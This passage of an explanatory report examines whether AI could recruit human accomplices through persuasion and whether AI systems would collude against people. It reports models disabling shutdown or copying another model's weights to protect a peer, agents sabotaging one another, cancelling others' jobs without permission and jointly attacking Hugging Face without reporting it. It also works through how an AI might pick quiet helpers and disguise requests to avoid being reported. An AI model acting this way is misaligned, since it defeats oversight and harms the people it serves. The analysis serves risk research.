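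Yet the methods that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, the two effects were almost uncorrelated. In the second, the fact-heavy approach was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16 points. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, and actions mainly among people who already did.

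An AI seeking helpers might therefore do better to look for sympathisers than to convert opponents. Cortés, for example, allied with peoples who already hated the Aztecs. For the same reason, the AI's lead in arguing about policy is weak evidence of its skill at getting people to act.

The effects also fade. In the 2025 project, 36 to 42% of the change in opinion remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to participants from the contests with human experts, typically ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, which was still more than the human persuaders' effect, which was no longer detectable. People who had talked to the AI about Save the Children were no more generous with a new £1 bonus four and a half months later. A secret helper might have to stay loyal for months, so an AI would need to keep the relationship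 going. It is unknown whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

People who helped an AI take over would risk far more than the participants in these studies did. Someone who signs a petition risks some unwanted email, but an engineer who smuggles out an AI's weights risks prison. The researchers also paid participants for their time and asked them to support respectable causes. A professional canvasser could not talk many strangers into a serious crime in ten minutes, and an AI three times as persuasive might not either.

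### Whether slightly superhuman persuasion would be enough

"Superhuman persuasion" can mean doing better than the best human persuaders at the same task, or getting people to do things that no human could get them to do. AI has achieved the first in short text conversations, but nobody has shown that the second is possible.

An AI attempting a takeover would not have to win over the public if a handful of people with the right access were enough. Cult leaders and spy recruiters have persuaded some people to take enormous risks, using only human abilities. An AI with similar skill could talk to thousands of people at once, for months if necessary, and concentrate on the few who responded. It might not need to start the conversations, since hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week.

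Some of the requests most useful to a misaligned AI would also seem harmless. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that such an AI could influence its auditors. An auditor who wrongly approves a system sacrifices nothing and doesn't knowingly betray anyone. The head of an AI company who already hopes its product is safe needs only a little reassurance. For requests like these, a modest advantage in argument could matter a great deal.

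The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier gives reasons to expect more resistance. In *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?* (2021), he argues that people evolved to be vigilant about what others tell them, because those who believed everything would often be misled. People reject messages that conflict with what they already believe, unless they trust the source or hear good arguments. An 80,000 Hours interview about his book *Not Born Yesterday* describes him as thinking that people are, if anything, too hard to influence, and that mass persuasion almost never changes public opinion much.

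Even people who accept a strange belief may not act on it. An UnHerd article on Mercier's book gives the example of vocal flat-earthers, who keep the belief separate from the rest of their lives. Similarly, an AI might convince someone that it deserved to be free without getting that person to do anything about it.

Mercier's case is strongest against mass persuasion, in which one message goes to many people who cannot reply. A chatbot can answer each objection, and in the 2025 project conversations were 41 to 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model. His two exceptions could also favour AI, because an assistant that has given good advice for years may have earned trust, and it can produce a plausible argument for almost anything. The participants who failed to notice false claims were not very vigilant, although they had little to lose by being wrong about a policy.

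Mercier's view fits the evidence so far better when people have a lot to lose by agreeing to a request than when they have little to lose. A flood of claims can sway people when they have almost nothing to lose by agreeing. An AI that disguised its requests as routine approvals or paid work would exploit this weakness, but if it openly asked for accomplices, people would have the most reason to be careful.

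### The risk of being reported

An AI that asks for help also reveals something about its plans, which a lone hacker does not. Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose that each person the AI approaches has a 1% chance of agreeing to help and a 5% chance of reporting the approach, and that people decide independently. After 100 approaches:

- The chance of at least one helper is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.
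- The chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99%.

The AI could improve its odds by approaching people one at a time and stopping as soon as someone agreed. Only the 6% of people who either agree or report the AI affect the result, assuming nobody does both. One in six of those people agrees, so the AI would have about a 17% chance of finding a helper before anyone reported it. If it needed three helpers, the chance would be (1/6)³, or about 0.5%.

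In this version, the chance of finding one helper in time depends on the ratio of the two rates. Tripling the share of people who agree raises that chance from 17% to 37.5%, and so does cutting the share who report by two-thirds. Choosing people who will keep quiet can therefore help the AI as much as being far more persuasive.

The calculation leaves out most of the factors that would decide a real case. An AI would choose people deliberately, and could look for those who were isolated, angry or already sympathetic. It could hide its purpose by presenting the work as an ordinary job, so that the person had nothing to report. A report might achieve nothing if it arrived among thousands of false alarms, or if nobody could tell which system had approached the person.

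Other omissions make recruitment look too easy. Developers can monitor an AI's conversations and pose as willing helpers to test it, so it might be caught even if everyone it approached stayed silent. A real helper might be useless, or might agree and then change sides. People's decisions would also not stay independent, because one well-publicised report would put everyone else on guard.

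## Whether AI systems would cooperate with one another against people

An AI that could not rely on human accomplices might seek help from other AI systems. Karnofsky assumes that millions of them would act together, and *AI 2027* assumes that even rival systems would strike a bargain to do so. Both assume that the systems would be willing as well as able to cooperate against people, but AI systems that work well together may still have no reason to do that.

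### Alice and Bob

Cooperation among AI systems would matter less if one brilliant mind could gain great power alone. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that humans gained their power this way. She compares Alice, a genius living in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Most of what Bob uses came from the intelligence of other people, who shared and accumulated discoveries that he inherited. Bob also benefits from better coordination, through banks and instant messages, whereas Alice's tribe might at best meet its neighbours occasionally.

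Ngo's visitor to the Stone Age is the reverse case, with Bob's knowledge but without his society. Both examples suggest that an AI somewhat more intelligent than a person would not achieve what a society can. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years. Grace points out that it took this long even though the mathematician John von Neumann worked on it.

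If human power comes from connection to a society, AI systems may be better placed to gain power than their individual intelligence suggests. Grace guesses that they will easily outdo people at drawing on humanity's knowledge and at coordinating, although unwritten knowledge, like the kind Lee describes in chip-making, may be harder for them to get.

But Bob's power also depends on his place in society. He can do much more with a job, money and a vote than he can in prison. AI systems may lack all three. People could refuse them property or legal rights, and could keep them out of positions of trust because nobody can check what they value. When an AI does useful work, its owner normally keeps the money, so the AI could be very productive for years without accumulating any power of its own.

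An AI might steal what people would not give it. People may also grant many AI systems a little authority each. One might run a company's payments, another its warehouse and a third its computers. None could do much alone, but together they could run the company. Grace's point about rights and roles therefore applies more to a single system than to a large group that cooperates.

### What would help AI systems cooperate

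Copies of one model are the most obvious allies because they have the same weights, often have the same goals, and can predict one another's behavior from their own. Systems with different goals might also have a common interest in weakening human control, since almost any goal becomes harder to achieve once people retrain the system or switch it off.

AI systems may also reach agreements more easily. Peter McCluskey, in *Cooperation with and between AGI's*, expects them to exchange their internal representations of a concept directly, without simplifying it into a word. He also expects them to negotiate faster. A blogger who wants to use a copyrighted picture may give up because finding the owner and agreeing on a price takes too long, but two AI systems could settle it in seconds.

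An agreement is only useful if each side expects the other to keep it. Yudkowsky thinks superintelligent systems could get this assurance by reasoning about one another's code. In the ideal version McCluskey describes, they would read the code, negotiate, and adopt a single utility function, a rule that scores every outcome by how good it is. Each would get at least as much as it could expect from a conflict.

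Suppose two equally strong systems are competing for resources worth 100, and a war between them would destroy a fifth of that. Each has an even chance of winning the remaining 80, so each can expect 40 from a war. Splitting the resources peacefully gives them 50 each. Both gain by agreeing, even though neither cares about the other's goals.

By the same reasoning, AI systems would have a motive to bargain with people strong enough to do damage. But Yudkowsky expects AI systems to leave people out of their deals, partly because people could not reason reliably about a superintelligence's code and so could not take part in agreements that depend on doing so.

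McCluskey doubts that merging goals would be so easy. An AI may not represent its values as an explicit utility function, and it might lie about what code it is running. He thinks this kind of merger is unlikely among systems at roughly human level. If one AI could inspect another and establish its goals, people with the same tools could do so too.

### What would keep them apart

AI systems from different companies serve different users and may have little reason to trust one another. Any of them could also report a plan for revolt, as a human recruit could.

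An AI that asks others to conspire against people risks being reported, and that risk depends on how similar the systems are. If it approaches 100 others that decide independently, and each has a 5% chance of reporting it, at least one report is almost certain. If the 100 are copies that all make the same decision, there is a 95% chance that none of them reports it. A conspiracy among copies could be much less likely to be reported than one among systems from many developers. But if the developer had trained the model to report such approaches reliably, every copy would do so.

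An AI might also gain by siding with people, who control the electricity and the computers and could reward it for exposing a plot. A system that expected to lose out after a takeover would have more reason to do so. But the AI would have to trust people's promises, and people's support would be worth less as AI systems became able to run things without them.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that AI systems would have a common cause against humans. He expects conflicts over power to divide along other lines, as they do among people. Clever people could perhaps defeat everyone else if they united, but they have never thought of themselves as a side. Hanson also rejects the comparison between humans facing AI and horses, which are very bad at coordinating and lost out to humans. Horses did not build humans or bring them into a horse society where each human began by serving a particular horse.

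Colonial history suggests that rivals can cooperate against others without feeling that they belong to one side. European powers fought one another repeatedly and still divided much of Africa among themselves without giving Africans a say. It was enough that they found agreements with one another more useful than agreements with the people whose land they were taking.

The same history partly supports Hanson, though. When Britain and France fought each other in North America, both had Native American allies, who had real bargaining power as long as the rivalry lasted. Rivalry among AI systems might protect people in the same way, but only while it lasted. Hanson seems right that being an AI is not in itself a reason to side with other AIs. Whether AIs had a common cause would depend on what they wanted and how much they still needed from people.

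### Drexler's case that people can prevent collusion

The engineer Eric Drexler argues that people can "readily" avoid collusion among superintelligent oracles, systems that only answer questions. In McCluskey's summary of the proposal, developers would use a variety of competing systems to suggest answers and others to criticise those answers. The systems would not remember earlier problems, and each would receive only the information it needed for its task.

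These conditions remove most of what cooperation depends on. A system with no memory cannot return a favour or build trust. One that knows little about its general circumstances may not know of any other systems to conspire with. Variety among the systems also makes them less likely to all make the same choice, and a single honest critic could spoil the plan.

McCluskey accepts that this could work and that the burden is not prohibitive, but he doubts that a typical software developer would accept it unless concern about collusion were widespread. He estimates a 50% chance that Drexler's ideas would give people enough time to find a more stable solution with AI advice.

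The market may favour the opposite kind of system. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicts that developers will train systems to cooperate, not just prompt them to. An AI is more useful to an employer if it can remember last week's work and message other agents. People may therefore not build the systems Drexler describes, even if he is right that they could.

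### Acting alike without agreeing

Many AI systems could act in similar ways without cooperating, as in Christiano's correlated automation failure. One test is whether each system would have acted as it did if it had known nothing about the others. If so, they were merely similar. Cooperation requires each to respond to what the others do or what it expects them to do.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives several examples of AI agents behaving alike. An agent here is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line. In an early version of one experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave their piece of work the same name. In another experiment, agents managing job queues flooded a shared system with requests. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

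Similarity can leave the agents themselves worse off. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports an experiment in which nine agents with identical prompts chose between two services without seeing one another's choices. One service could finish six jobs and the other two. When all nine learned that the larger service was working again and chose it, only six of a possible eight jobs got done. If each agent had chosen the larger service with a probability of 81%, an average of 7.3 jobs would have got done.

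Anthropic's pricing experiment is closer to cooperation. Between three and eight agents sold the same goods, each trying to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, nobody proposed a deal, but they still matched prices to the penny by watching a public list. They were responding to one another, not just behaving alike. The agents were willing to cooperate at their customers' expense, but human firms do this too, and the experimenters had asked the agents to raise profits.

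Using a greater variety of systems would make both deliberate alliances and failures that come from similarity less likely.

### How well AI agents work together

Recent experiments suggest that AI agents are often bad at working as a team. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Anthropic Claude model. They ran most combinations of model and team design about 30 times. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

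The agents could not meet both of their goals. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 patients, for an average cost of at least (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445. The agents therefore had to decide how much safety to give up.

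Teams usually gave up more than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. For Opus 4.1, an older model, the gap was only 5 points. But more capable models did not always have larger gaps. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

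Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each team member leaves a problem to someone else. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often and were less likely to fix the harm they found. Adjusting for testing, finding harm and trying to fix it removed 84% of the gap. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. Teams did about as well as single agents when one member was in charge of safety and the manager had written down the safety requirements.

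These teams endangered simulated patients without agreeing to harm anyone. The experiment therefore tested how well the agents shared responsibility, and gives no evidence that they were willing to cooperate against people. It included only Claude models, so other companies' systems might behave differently.

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that each served a different user. They tested five models in 77 scenarios across four settings, including a shared computing budget, a queue for merging software changes and a fully booked clinic. In each scenario, they compared a single agent that served everyone with a team of separate agents. The results for two Claude models, when team members could message one another, were as follows:

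| Setting and measure | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget (share of the best possible value) | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software queue (share of the best possible value) | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic (urgent patient seen in time, displaced patient rebooked) | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the computing setting, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Some GPT and Qwen agents repeatedly cancelled or cut back other agents' jobs without permission. In the fourth setting, which involved group orders and bookings, a single agent honoured one user's special request about twice as often as a team did.

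Like the sepsis experiment, this one measured skill, not willingness to act against people. The teams' weakness was often easy to correct, so it offers little reassurance about Karnofsky's millions of workers. In the clinic, a few extra instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, higher than the single agent's. AI systems planning a takeover could also give one another instructions, if they knew which ones would help.

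Anthropic found that newer models were sometimes better at sharing information. In one test, each of four agents in a group held only some of the facts needed for a decision. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the right option about 85% of the time, compared with 17 to 36% for groups of other models. But single agents with all the facts were right nearly every time.

In another experiment, 45 agents with a shared forum found 266 flaws in open-source software, while agents working separately found 21. But the group used about four times as much computing and could search more of the code. In the parts that both searched, cooperation had no clear advantage relative to the computing used.

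### Whether AI agents take one another's side

Copies of the same model do not always cooperate. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The copies treated one another's interference as deliberate and began locking each other out and sabotaging each other's work. With two older models, most of the 120 runs ended by force or never settled, while with Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce.

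A truce between agents can be good or bad for the people in charge. In many of the peaceful runs, the agents apologised and asked a human to step in. In several Mythos 5 runs, they instead held a contest to see whose program ran best, and the losing agents gave up what their own users had asked for. Their cooperation overrode human instructions, but it hardly amounted to siding with AI against people, since each user wanted something different.

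*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested five models from different companies in seven settings for signs that they care how other models fare. In one setting, an agent had just enough time on a shared computer to finish its work. A second agent then arrived and could do nothing unless the first gave way. In another setting, an agent read messages from an agent struggling with a mathematical proof. Gemini 3.1 Pro offered practical help in 29% of sessions.

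Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini were more considerate towards models of their own family, while Grok 4.3 was less considerate towards other Groks. Averaged across settings, these differences reached 13 percentage points. If the same preferences carried over to a conflict with people, which nobody has shown, some alliances would form more easily among one company's models than between models from different companies. The experiment measured willingness to help other AI systems, mostly when helping would do people little harm. When Cassel and colleagues asked models to run experiments that might harm other models, some of those asked refused or added protections, but the researchers saw no secret sabotage.

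However, models have disobeyed people to protect other models. Researchers at two University of California campuses put models in scenarios where following an order would shut down another AI (Toback, 2026, *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That*). *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that every model tested, including models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and three Chinese developers, acted to protect the other one at least some of the time. Some disabled the shutdown or copied the other model's weights elsewhere. The computer scientist Dawn Song told Fortune that the prompt did not mention protecting other models (*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026).

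This is laboratory evidence of willingness to act against human instructions on another AI's behalf. It is weaker evidence of cooperation, because the protected model did not have to do anything in return. The motive is also unclear, since a model might avoid deleting another for the same reason a careful employee hesitates to destroy a colleague's work. The fictional company in the test was called OpenBrain, like the one in *AI 2027*, so some models may have recognised the story and played their part in it.

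A real incident in July 2026 involved cooperation on a much larger scale. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on computer security tasks, many of which were impossible to complete as instructed. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. They also found that about 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one unreleased model.

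The agents divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. They knew the attack was outside their assignment, but joined partly because they thought it would help the group and partly because they were generally inclined to help their peers. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) quotes one agent's reasoning: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

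Only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* likewise notes a lack of evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the group. If each of the 1,200 agents had even a 1% chance of reporting the others, independently of the rest, the chance that none would do so was about 1 in 170,000. The agents were evidently either very unlikely to report or very alike in their decisions, as copies of one model would tend to be. The argument that conspirators could not trust one another did not hold in this case.

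Unlike the team experiments, the incident shows agents that were both able and willing to break human rules together. But the agents were trying to pass a test, and the investigators did not examine whether they would have joined in something worse. One researcher noted that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, so they may have treated requests from other agents as instructions. Wijk and colleagues relied on another AI to read most of the records, and they warn that it may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated.

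The agents also may not have seen one another as separate. Cassel and colleagues suggest that the agents might have regarded the whole group as a larger self, which would make their apparent sacrifice for others closer to self-interest. This motive might not extend to another company's models.

### People are organised too

The hunters who drove bison over cliffs were organised in a way the bison could not match. People have states, armies and companies, and AI systems would have to cooperate well enough to defeat these institutions or take them over. Greater numbers alone would not decide the outcome, since even Lanchester's square law gives the larger side an advantage only when its members can fight at the same time. AI systems also depend, at least at first, on computers that people own, whereas the hunters had their own robes and spears.

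AI systems could exploit weaknesses in how people organise. Competition may lead companies and countries to keep a dangerous system running, as in *AI 2027*. People are also slow to agree on a response, while AI systems might coordinate in minutes.

Grace argues that we should compare advanced AI agents with people who have the latest AI tools, not with people working unaided. If people can use similar abilities without handing over decisions, the agents' advantage may be small. But the more people rely on AI agents for their strength, the more the outcome depends on which side those agents take.

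Suppose people have a strength of 40, the AI systems that obey them add another 40, and hostile AI has 30. People then lead 80 to 30. If half of the obedient systems change sides, the lead shrinks to 60 to 50, and if all of them do, people are behind 40 to 70. Each defection shifts the gap by twice the system's strength, because people lose that strength and their opponents gain it.

McCluskey uses cats to illustrate the position of the party that is worse at cooperating. Cats are very good at getting individual people to feed them and take them to a vet. But people also encourage one another to have cats neutered, and vets organise to make this easier. A cat cannot influence any of this, however fond its owner is. Unlike cats, people can at least join the discussion among AI systems, as long as those systems make their agreements in terms that people can follow.
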